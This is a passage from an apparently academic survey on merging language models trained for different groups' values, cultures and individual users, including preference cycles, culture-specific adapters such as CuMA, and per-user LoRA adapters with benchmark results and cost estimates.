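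A person who ranks honesty above autonomy may still put autonomy first when the lie is trivial, so one could object that the test is too strict. But the order should hold on average, and it did in a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Without any instruction about values, GPT-5-mini chose honesty over justice in 56.8% of the English dilemmas and justice over autonomy in 69.5%. If each value had a single score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, these rates would predict honesty over autonomy in 75% of cases, and GPT-5-mini chose it in 70%.

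*Utility Engineering* (2025) compared 23 language models and found that preference cycles were rarer in larger models, so larger models might chain values better than the two small ones. None of this evidence comes from merges, however, and Agarwal and Choudhury leave open whether their results hold at larger sizes. Their tests also allowed only one-letter answers. The human-written set has 60 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values, so a single dilemma shifts the accuracy for a pair by five percentage points.

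### Cycles that come from the groups

Even a perfect merging method can produce an incoherent model if the groups' combined preferences are incoherent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the values as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Honesty | Justice | Autonomy |
| Group 2 | Justice | Autonomy | Honesty |
| Group 3 | Autonomy | Honesty | Justice |

Groups 1 and 3 put honesty above justice, groups 1 and 2 put justice above autonomy, and groups 2 and 3 put autonomy above honesty. Each group ranks the values consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections, before the Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785.

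No ranking of the three values can satisfy all three majorities. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. A single reward model trained on these groups' pooled choices would give the three values equal scores, because each value wins half of its comparisons on average. A developer who let the majority decide each pair separately would get the same three stances that Agarwal and Choudhury used.

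Averaging scores avoids the cycle. The next table keeps the groups' rankings and adds an invented score for how much each group cares about each value.

| | Honesty | Justice | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Group 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Average with group 3's scores doubled | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Averages are numbers, so they always form an order. Here justice comes first and honesty last, even though two groups prefer honesty to justice. But doubling group 3's scores puts autonomy first without changing any group's ranking. Averaging therefore works only if a point means the same to every group, an assumption that was also a problem for the fairness rules.

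In principle, a merge can inherit this coherence. Where the linear approximation from the previous section holds, an even merge averages the models' logits. Let s_i(H) and s_i(J) be the scores that group i's model gives to honesty and justice, and suppose that the gap between them sets the log-odds of its choice. The merged model's log-odds are then

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \big(s_i(H) - s_i(J)\big) = \bar{s}(H) - \bar{s}(J)$$

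where s̄ is the average score. The merge behaves as if it had one score for each value, so it can't produce a cycle.

But fine-tuning may not produce models with such scores. If the training data always marks the group's preferred side as right, however narrow the preference, the model can become equally certain about every pair. Suppose each group's model chooses its preferred side 98% of the time for all three pairs, which gives log-odds of 3.89 for that side. On each pair, two models favor one side and the third favors the other, so the merged log-odds are (3.89 + 3.89 − 3.89)/3 = 1.30. The merged model then chooses honesty over justice, justice over autonomy and autonomy over honesty, each 79% of the time.

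In this case averaging becomes majority voting, and the merge reproduces the groups' cycle even though each parent is consistent and the linear approximation is exact. Output mixing would give the same result, as would choosing one of the three models at random for each question, though with about 66% in place of 79%. A better merge rule can't fix this, but it would help to have training data that records how close each choice was, for example the share of a group's members who chose each side.

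### How consistent the models are before merging

A cycle in a merged model could also come from its parent models, since ordinary language models often lack a stable order of values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each model went through 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders.

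In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely choice on every pair. Random choices on all 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But the model chose the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or changed the pattern of inconsistent choices where no ranking fit.

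Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choices across all 12 sets. Four of the five models then appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. A developer who tests a merged model by averaging over many wordings could therefore find an order of values that the model doesn't follow under any single wording.

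Other studies have also found inconsistent preferences in models. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found cycles in how several models ranked broad human values such as tradition and conformity, and attributed them to cues in particular situations. Chawla and colleagues had seven open models choose between the two items in every possible pair from sets of 50. No single ranking with random noise could account for the choices. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

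Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times. For most models and tasks, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. They suggest the rankings come from training on text from millions of authors and feedback from many raters with incompatible values. People's choices in the car dilemmas also split into several patterns. In the largest (59%), people protected children and pregnant women, while in another (26%), they protected doctors, executives and other high-status people.

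If this is right, each model that goes into a merge may already be an unresolved mixture of rankings. But a model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several outlooks, because some of the apparent pluralism about values could be confusion. The same method also found multiple rankings of American cities by population, which is a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one.

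### Training several values together

Combining values can affect how firmly a model holds them as well as how it orders them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values drawn from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured how support for the others changed. The results bear on DisAlign's claim that values are entangled. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected support for the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The similarity of the models' internal activations while applying the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45.

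They then trained 64 versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, each on six values at once. To test how stable a version's values were, they inserted a message that violated them into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether its next answer followed the values again. Versions whose six values had more similar activations recovered more often. The correlation was 0.43, so similarity accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how the versions ranked on recovery. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not predict recovery.

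Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained one model on the six values jointly instead of merging weights, and they tested recovery from a planted message, not whether the model ranks values consistently. Their values also come from one document and are meant to be compatible. Still, if dissimilar values make a jointly trained model easier to push off course, a merge of models aligned to opposed groups' values could be at least as fragile, and developers would have to test for it.

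### Three outcomes on a contested question

Suppose two groups' models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and a developer merges them evenly. The merged model could settle on a middle answer, give different answers to different wordings, or lose any stable stance. The table gives invented percentages of "yes" answers when users ask the question in four ways and the model must answer yes or no.

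| Outcome | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle answer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | The same intermediate position each time |
| Answers vary with wording | 95 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 50 | A firm yes or no, depending on the wording |
| No stable stance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes, no or evasion, at random |

All three outcomes have the same average. Comparing the wordings identifies the second, but only free-text answers can separate the first from the third, because a one-letter test like the one in *Geometry of Values* can't distinguish a compromise from a random choice.

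Merges of personality traits, which are closer to style than to group values, have produced something like a middle answer. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model for high or low levels of five traits, such as agreeableness. They added one delta at a time to the reference model, scaled by different coefficients, and had a GPT model rate the answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The correlation between coefficient and rating was above 0.9, and coefficients below 1 gave ratings between those of the reference model and the fine-tuned model.

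An average rating of 3 can come from moderate answers or from a mix of extreme ones, so these scores don't show that the individual answers were moderate. Control also weakened when Sun and colleagues merged deltas for all five traits, with the average correlation dropping to 0.58. It was 0.65 when they randomly deleted half of each delta and enlarged the rest to reduce interference. Prompting alone, with a description of the desired personality, gave 0.83. Each merge used either the high or the low version of each trait, never both.

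Some models have also lost a stable stance, most clearly Agarwal and Choudhury's chained models, which chose almost at random. Subtracting a whole delta did similar damage in both studies. When Sun and colleagues subtracted personality deltas to induce the opposite trait, the model began to answer with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. They write that subtracting a low-trait delta raised the trait's score, but the scores in their table are below the original model's for all five traits.

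A merge can also preserve one parent's behaviour and lose most of the other's. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of a model trained to recognise harm with one trained to refuse harmful requests, which are again two behaviours rather than two groups' values. Under all four merge rules tested, the merged models still resisted 81.1% to 85.3% of attacks, but none classified more than 12.9% of the harm-recognition cases correctly. Training had changed the refusal model's weights more, and where the two parents' changes to a weight went in opposite directions, the merged weight moved in the refusal model's direction 73.5% of the time. The researchers did not repeat the merge with weight changes of equal overall size, so they can't tell how much of the collapse was due to size.

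It is unknown whether merging makes a model's answers depend more on wording, but unmerged models already have this weakness. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues and varied the prompts in four ways, for example by adding a counterargument or switching language. The stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. When asked directly, GPT-5 agreed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, but it reversed its position after a short counterargument.

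No published study appears to have merged models trained on opposed values and then asked the merged model a contested question in several wordings. The experiment would need no new training if the value-specific models already existed. Developers would put each wording to the merged model and to the models it was made from (its parents) many times, collect free-text answers, and count how often each model changed sides. The results would count against the merge only if the merged model changed sides more often than its parents.

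## Whether merging works for cultures and languages

When developers want one model to serve several groups, the groups are most often speakers of different languages or citizens of different countries. Some researchers have merged models trained in different languages. Others have trained a separate model for each culture and compared the results with one jointly trained model. None of the works discussed here merges the weights of models trained for different cultures, so the evidence on that kind of merging is indirect.

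### Merging models trained in different languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Diverse Multi-Task Learning*, compared merging with data mixing in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. (Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness has almost the same title.) Their reference model was Aya 23, Cohere's multilingual model with 8 billion weights. They used GPT-4 to judge whether answers to provocative prompts were harmful and to compare answers to 200 ordinary prompts with Aya 23's.

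In one experiment, six models were fine-tuned, each in a different language on general data mixed with 15% safety data, and then merged with TIES, a majority-vote merge rule. Compared with one model trained on all six languages together, the merged model gave up to 6.6% fewer harmful answers and had a win rate up to 3.8 percentage points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better still, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general quality.

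Aakanksha and colleagues take the drop when going from three languages to six as a sign of interference between languages. This fits *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025), which describes interference between merged tasks as growing with the number of tasks. But the three languages were also the most closely related, so the drop may come from adding distant languages rather than from adding more languages.

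In the other experiment they trained one model for safety and one for general quality, both in all six languages, and merged the two. The table compares the merge with a model trained by DPO on mixed data. It gives the reduction in harmful answers and the win rate, both relative to Aya 23. (Some of the changes quoted in the paper's text differ from its tables, which are the source of these figures.)

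| Language | Harm reduction, mixed data (%) | Harm reduction, merge (%) | Win rate, mixed data (%) | Win rate, merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8 | 56.1 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| Hindi | 42.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Arabic | 57.9 | 61.8 | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| French | 42.2 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 49.6 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| Russian | 58.1 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 77.5 |

Merging produced better answers in every language. It also improved safety by about 3 points on average, with large gains in Hindi and French but worse results than mixing in English and Spanish.

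The data mixture was also a weak baseline. The DPO model trained on safety data alone beat it on both harm reduction (68.2% against 54.7%) and win rate (75.0% against 71.0%). The merged model's harm reduction was 10 points lower than the safety-only model's, and its win rate was 3 points higher.

The merge in the table used SLERP, which interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, the first model gets the coefficient sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω, which approaches the ordinary 1 − t as the angle shrinks. Copies of one reference model point in almost the same direction, so SLERP should behave much like a plain average, but the plain average did clearly worse, with a harm reduction of 48.6% and a win rate of 75.0%. The gap more likely arose because Aakanksha and colleagues let the proportions vary from layer to layer in every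 method except the plain average.

In *DiM³*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged models that handle many languages with models that handle images, and tested the results in 57 languages. Their rule sets separate proportions for each column of a weight matrix, based on how much each parent changed the column's length and direction. It did better than the existing merge rules they tried. They warn that simply adding the two deltas is reliable only when the deltas are compatible. *Merge to Mix* (2025) reports that merged models sometimes beat models fine-tuned on the corresponding mixture of data.

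These results all concern abilities and qualities of answers. Aakanksha and colleagues translated their general training data and the prompts for both tests from English, and they used GPT-4 as the judge for every language. The Hindi model therefore learned to give the kind of answer that the English dataset rewards, but in Hindi. Six models trained this way have the same standard for a good answer and differ mainly in the language they write in. Merging them is much easier than merging models whose users disagree.

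### Building a model for one culture

The simplest way to adapt a model to a culture is to name the culture in the prompt. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) notes that this works less well for cultures the model has learned little about, and that good fine-tuning data for those cultures is also the hardest to find. Two projects from 2024 tried to make up for the shortage of data by using the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, politics and family.

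In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) trained models on people's actual survey answers. They picked 50 survey questions and had GPT-4 rephrase each one many times, keeping the answer fixed. They then fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each of nine cultures, for about six dollars per model. The model for English-speaking culture, for example, learned to disagree that men make better political leaders than women, while the model for Arabic culture learned to agree strongly. They also trained one joint model on all nine sets of answers, with a line in the prompt identifying the culture each answer came from.

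Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, used the survey differently. Their method, CultureSPA, doesn't train on anyone's survey answers:

1. The model, Llama-3-8B, reads 260 survey questions as examples and writes about 13,000 new ones on the same topics.
2. It answers each new question once without any cultural instruction, then 18 more times as a person from each of 18 countries.
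3. The researchers keep only the answers that changed when they named a country, 62,127 in all.
4. They fine-tune the model on those answers, either jointly or with a separate model for each country.

The model thus learns from its own beliefs about Kenyans or Thais, which could be stereotypes. Xu, Leng and colleagues reply that the answers that change are more likely to be accurate, while those that stay the same mostly reflect the model's default bias. When they trained on the unchanged answers instead, the match with Asian and African countries got significantly worse.

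They use the real survey only for scoring. If a_j is the answer that most people in a country gave to question j, coded as a number, and r_j is the model's answer, the score is

$$S = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - r_j)^2}}{\text{largest possible distance}}\right)$$

This reduces each country to its most common answers. On a yes-or-no question, a country that splits 51 to 49 gets the same entry as one that is almost unanimous, and the opposite entry from one that splits 49 to 51. A model could score 100 without ever expressing a view that nearly half the population holds.

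### One joint model or one for each culture

The two projects reached opposite conclusions about joint training, and a 2026 test supported CultureSPA's. The PlurVA-LLM 2026 shared task, in which research teams worked on the same data, required one system that could make value judgments for China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes one entry, which compared a shared LoRA adapter with three separate ones.

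| Work | What the test measured | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 9 cultures | Detecting hate speech, spam and similar content; gain over GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | Just over 4% |
| Xu, Leng and colleagues, 18 countries | Match with majority survey answers, out of 100 | 66.75 | 67.29 |
| Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 3 countries | Accuracy on value questions | 0.770 | 0.796 |

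Li and colleagues suggest that their joint model did worse because data from different cultures became entangled. If so, merging could have the same problem, but their main tests are only distantly related to values. For example, recognising spam in Turkish takes little knowledge of what Turks believe. They rely on a psychological theory that attitudes predict behaviour, but the link from 50 survey answers to content moderation is indirect.

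CultureSPA's comparison is more relevant, but the differences are tiny. The original model scored 66.22 when the prompt named the country, and joint training added about one point to that while separate training added about half a point. With only a fifth of the data, the separate models scored higher than the joint model, at 66.19 compared with 65.52. The joint model's gains were also uneven, with its score rising by 2.6 points for Kenya and falling by 1.5 for Ethiopia.

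The shared adapter's lead in the third row is partly an artefact. For Sri Lanka, the shared adapter scored 0.890 and the separate one 0.834, but the shared adapter had extra training questions and scored 0.873 without them. For Indonesia, the shared adapter scored 0.715 and the separate one 0.687. Some of that gap may come from showing the answer options in several orders, which alone had raised the shared adapter's score from 0.689. For China, which had the most data, the separate adapter was slightly ahead, at 0.788 compared with 0.785. Sharing seems to help most where data is scarce, which is a reasonable argument for some kind of pooling.

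But the joint models in all three projects are told which culture to answer for, and they select that culture's answers from the several sets they hold. Their success is evidence that one model's weights can serve several cultures, but not that the same answers suit everybody.

It is also unclear whether a merged model could select the right culture's answers when the prompt names a country. A joint model is trained on the same question with "Kenyan" and "Thai" in the prompt and different answers attached, so it learns that the label matters. Each separate CultureSPA model is trained with only its own country's label, so nothing in the Kenyan model's training teaches it to answer differently for "Thai". After merging, a prompt that names Kenya might produce Kenyan answers or just answers that reflect the average of all 18 models.

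Testing this would take little compute because the 18 models share a reference model. Researchers could merge them, ask the merged model the questions while naming each country in turn, and compare its scores with the joint model's 67.29. They could then ask the questions without naming a country to see which country's answers it gives by default.

### The case for keeping cultures in separate adapters

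Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that a single set of weights is unsuited to representing conflicting cultures. They claim that people's values form separate clusters, and that a model fitted to all the clusters at once ends up with values that fall between them. They call this mean collapse.

Their proof represents each group's values as a bell curve and the model as a single bell curve that has to cover them all. If the groups make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the data and have centres μ₁ and μ₂, the best-fitting model has its centre at

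$$\mu^* = \pi_1 \mu_1 + \pi_2 \mu_2$$

For two equal groups whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the position in the middle is roughly 2 exp(−δ²/8) times as common as a group's typical position. At a distance of 6 it is 0.02 times as common, so the model would express a view that almost nobody holds. The approximation assumes that the groups are far apart. If their centres are two or fewer standard deviations apart, the two curves overlap so much that the middle is the most common position, and an average is a sensible answer.

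Unlike a single bell curve, a language model can give half its probability to each of two extreme answers. The proof also leaves out any information about who is asking, so it is a better description of a merge that must give everyone the same answer than of the models in Sun, Wang and colleagues' own experiments, which all had access to the user's profile.

Their alternative, CuMA, attaches eight LoRA adapters to a frozen model and uses two at a time. A small text-reading model turns the user's age, country, religion and other details into a list of numbers. A router combines these numbers with the main model's internal state at the current token, scores all eight adapters and keeps the best two. If i runs over the chosen adapters, the layer's output is

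$$h' = W_0 h + \sum_i g_i B_i A_i h$$

where h is the input to the layer and the weights g_i add up to one. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the two adapters weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This is a merge of two deltas, made afresh for each user and each token. Developers don't assign adapters to cultures. The router and the adapters learn a division of labour together during training.

The main test used WorldValuesBench, in which the model predicts the answers of individual survey respondents from 65 countries. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The second measure is how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match people's answers, so lower is better.

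| Method | Accuracy (%) | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 34.92 | 0.286 |
| One LoRA adapter for everyone | 40.06 | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.54 | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA, several adapters, routing by text alone | 45.36 | 0.279 |
| CuMA, routing by text alone | 47.08 | 0.197 |
| CuMA, all eight adapters blended | 48.08 | 0.227 |
| CuMA | 50.64 | 0.188 |

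CuMA beat full fine-tuning by 5 points of accuracy while training only about 4% as many weights. Routing by demographics accounts for 3.6 points of its score. Without it, CuMA still did better than HydraLoRA, so some of its lead comes from other parts of the design.

The row in which all eight adapters contribute is the closest to a merge. Blending them lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, which Sun, Wang and colleagues interpret as mean collapse returning. The blend was still 2.5 points more accurate than full fine-tuning, and about level with it on the second measure. These results suggest that blending adapters works tolerably well and that selecting them works better. The evidence for ordinary merging is weaker, because the router still adjusted the blend to each user, whereas a soup has fixed coefficients.

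There is better evidence that the router separates groups. For the same question, different demographic groups shared 76.4% of their adapters on school mathematics and 18.2% on survey questions. Random picks of two adapters from eight would overlap by 25% on average, so on values the router separated groups more than chance would. It also placed countries with similar survey profiles close together without being told to.

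The evidence for mean collapse itself is weaker. Sun, Wang and colleagues report that models with a single adapter spread their predictions more widely over the answers than CuMA did. A model that favors middle answers could produce that pattern, but so could one that divides its probability between two extremes, or one that has less information about the respondent.

In open conversation, CuMA's answers beat the base model's in 78.2% of comparisons on one dataset, against 68.5% for full fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged these comparisons and had also supplied the reward in the last stage of training, so CuMA may partly have learned GPT-4o's assumptions about each nationality. Five researchers checked 100 cases and put CuMA's win rate at 74%. They judged whether an answer fitted the culture's profile in the World Values Survey, rather than giving their own preferences as members of the cultures.

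Separation also has practical drawbacks. A smaller version of CuMA took 125 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 46 for a single LoRA adapter. CuMA requires users to disclose their religion, ethnicity and similar details, or the operator to guess them. Its eight adapters have no names, whereas in *Modular Pluralism* people can see which community a comment comes from.

### How people and models differ

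In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best data on whether cultures form separate clusters. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw everyday chatbot requests, such as one for travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two leaned towards opposite values, and the fourth was a default answer from an ordinary model.

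The analysis used the two main dimensions on which World Values Survey answers differ. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely, with a substantial share in every combination of the two, but their scores formed a single peak around the balanced position.

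That counts against the theory of mean collapse but doesn't refute it. A model at the centre of a single hump would be close to many people, but each person's score is an average over many requests. Someone who wants a religious answer about grief and a secular one about travel scores in the middle without wanting a middling answer to either. The two dimensions are also broad, so groups could still be far apart on a particular question.

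The models varied much less than the people. Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to 21 leading models, and almost all of the English answers favored secular and self-expressive values. Those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. These models sit well to one side of the average person, so the common complaint that models follow the average may understate the problem.

This matters for merging because preference data usually consists of choices among answers that models wrote. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model included one that expressed traditional values, and only 30% included one that expressed survival values. If a religious group and a secular group both choose among four secular answers, their choices can't show how their values differ. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods, including DPO, could not learn these values properly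 even from PRISM, the most diverse open dataset before theirs.

Developers who trained value-specific models on such data would get models that hardly disagree. Merging those models would appear to work, with little sign of interference and good scores from both groups on the tests that came with the data, because the disagreement would have disappeared before the merge.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. Models trained on these sets then learned the four kinds of values much better, whichever training method was used. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The dataset would be good for training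 national models to merge, or better, models for groups within each nation.

### Language, country and conversation

Using language as a stand-in for culture makes merging look easier than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models' answers in French, Italian or Portuguese leaned towards the same values as their English answers, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. So the prompt's language has some effect on the values a model expresses, but answering in French doesn't make a model adopt French values.

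A model can also learn a culture's values without training in its language. CultureLLM's models learned from English questions and did better on tests in local languages than models trained on translations of the same data. And one language can cover several cultures. Li and colleagues define Arabic culture by averaging the answers of Jordan and Iraq, and Spanish-speaking culture by averaging those of Mexico and Argentina. If Jordan's answer to a question were 1 and Iraq's were 3, the Arabic model would learn 2, which might be the view of neither country. The culture-specific model would then already contain an unexamined merge of two countries' values.

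National labels have the same defect on a smaller scale, and they raise the question of who counts as a group. In the Sri Lankan part of PlurVA, for example, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke ask in their prompt for familiarity with the values of the Sinhalese, Tamil, Muslim and Burgher communities, but every question is in Sinhala, the language of the Sinhalese majority. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would serve Tamil speakers.

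The Indonesian data offers a partial solution because five people answered each question. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke's accuracy rose from 0.651 when they trained on the majority's answer alone to 0.689 when they kept all five answers as separate examples. Ali and colleagues also found that majority voting did worse than keeping every rating. Data of this kind would also suit merging, which requires information about how close each choice was.

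Most of these tests are multiple choice, and Xu, Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only survey questions. Survey answers show what people say they believe, which may not be what they want from a chatbot. General knowledge can also raise scores on some value tests. For example, the extra training questions that raised Kotalawala and Jayatilleke's Sri Lankan score were school questions on civics and health.

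A survey answer, like the one-letter dilemmas in *Geometry of Values*, can't show whether a merged model has found a compromise. A model merged for two groups that answer 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale can answer 5. But when a woman asks whether to take a job her parents oppose, the same model may side with one group if she mentions her career and with the other if she mentions her family.

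## Whether users can be served by their own adapters or chosen coefficients

Developers can't infer what a user wants from her country alone, but they can learn it from her past behaviour or by asking her, and then adjust the model for her. They can train a separate adapter for each user, or have users share a few value-specific models and let each user choose the merge coefficients. Both designs avoid averaging the preferences of people who disagree, at least for answers that only one person reads. Nearly all the evidence concerns personal habits, such as how someone tags films, or qualities of summaries and chat answers, so it provides little information about values held by groups.

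### One adapter for each user

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early example of per-user adapters, UserAdapter (2021), which learned a short prefix for each user and left the rest of the model frozen. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, used LoRA adapters instead and called their method One PEFT Per User. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA.) They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on other people's data to teach it each task, then froze it and trained a separate adapter on each user's history.

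They tested the method on seven tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization, using the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. The average history ranged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product ratings. They mainly compared the method with retrieval, which searches a user's history for items similar to the current request and adds them to the prompt. In the table, the text scores measure word overlap with what the user actually wrote.

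| Task | No personalization | Four past items in the prompt | Adapter alone | Adapter and four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation, accuracy (%) | 65.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Categorising news, accuracy (%) | 78.7 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Tagging films, accuracy (%) | 47.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| Rating products, average error (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
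| Writing headlines, overlap | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Writing paper titles, overlap | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrasing tweets, overlap | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The adapter alone beat the unpersonalized model on all seven tasks, but on five of them it did worse than putting four retrieved items in the prompt. Some of these gaps are tiny. On the citation test, which had 123 questions, the difference is a single answer. A written summary of the user's history, placed in the prompt without any adapter, reached 75.6% on that test. The adapter seems most useful as an addition to retrieval, since combining the two did better than retrieval alone on every task.

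Adapters have a clearer advantage when a user asks for something new. Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 least relevant items in each history. Retrieval then scored 0.475 on paper titles, no better than the unpersonalized model, while the adapter scored 0.493. In one example, a user often tagged films "based on a book". The adapter learned this habit, but retrieval missed it because the few past films it found were not similar enough.

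Different users' adapters also had a lot in common, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. That would make them easier to merge than deltas at right angles, although some of the similarity may come from the task or from shared starting values. Predicting a film tag is also very different from settling a moral disagreement. *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark somewhat closer to such disagreement, with tasks on which users can want different outputs for the same input.

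### What a million adapters cost

A LoRA adapter of rank 8 on a square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. If developers adapt two such matrices in each of 32 layers, one user's adapter holds about 4.2 million numbers, or about 8.4 MB at 16 bits per number. Adapters for a million users would take up about 8.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

Training is a greater burden than storage. According to a follow-up paper, *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024), One PEFT Per User needs about 20 minutes on one graphics processor and 17 MB of storage for each user of the product-rating task. (The adapter above would take 17 MB at 32 bits per number.) Training adapters for a million users would take about 38 years on a single processor, and the adapters would need updating as people's interests changed. Someone with only a few past items may also have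 too little data to train on.

### Assembling and generating adapters

Personalized Pieces avoids most of this training by building a new user's adapter from parts of other people's:

1. The method sorts potential sharers into 50 clusters by their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each cluster.
2. It splits these adapters into pieces, where a piece is the pair of matrices B and A at one layer. Each piece gets a "gate", a list of numbers that indicates which kinds of text the piece suits.
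3. It runs the new user's history through the model. At each layer, it compares the model's internal state with the gates and keeps the best-matching pieces.
4. It averages the chosen pieces, giving more weight to better matches.

If S is the set of chosen sharers at a layer, the new user's delta there is

$$\Delta W = \sum_{s \in S} w_s B_s A_s$$

This is a merge with its own coefficients at every layer. It averages the products BA, which avoids the error from averaging B and A separately. For each user, the system needs to store only the names of the pieces and their weights, which take about 38 times less space than a full adapter. Assembly takes about seven times less computation than training.

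On five of six LaMP tasks, assembled adapters scored about as well as individually trained ones or better. The exception was film tagging, where they scored 41.0% and individually trained adapters scored 46.3%. Borrowing whole adapters worked much worse. On citations, it was 48.0% accurate, compared with 53.6% for the model with no personalization and 59.2% for assembled adapters. So it seems people's habits can be recombined, at least on these tasks, though a user's nearest match may be a poor substitute.

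The pool of sharers determines which adapter a new user can get. Tan and colleagues found that performance was stable under three ways of choosing sharers, but they warn that biases in users' data could spread through the community. A person whose outlook no sharer holds will still receive an adapter, but it will be assembled from the contributions of people with different outlooks.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, generate each user's adapter with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, instead of using a pool. Their hypernetwork, Profile-to-PEFT, turns a text profile of the user into a list of numbers and computes a complete LoRA adapter from it in one pass. During training, it learns from many users' later behaviour which adapters suit which profiles. At deployment, it was 33 times faster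 than training an adapter for each user.

The next table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B on three classification tasks and six writing tasks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Text overlap | Time per answer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 50.5 | 0.207 | 32 |
| One adapter shared by everyone | 52.2 | 0.214 | 31 |
| Profile in the prompt | 56.5 | 0.214 | 67 |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5 | 0.224 | 462 |
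| Adapter trained for each user | 56.8 | 0.221 | 36 |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 58.0 | 0.244 | 40 |

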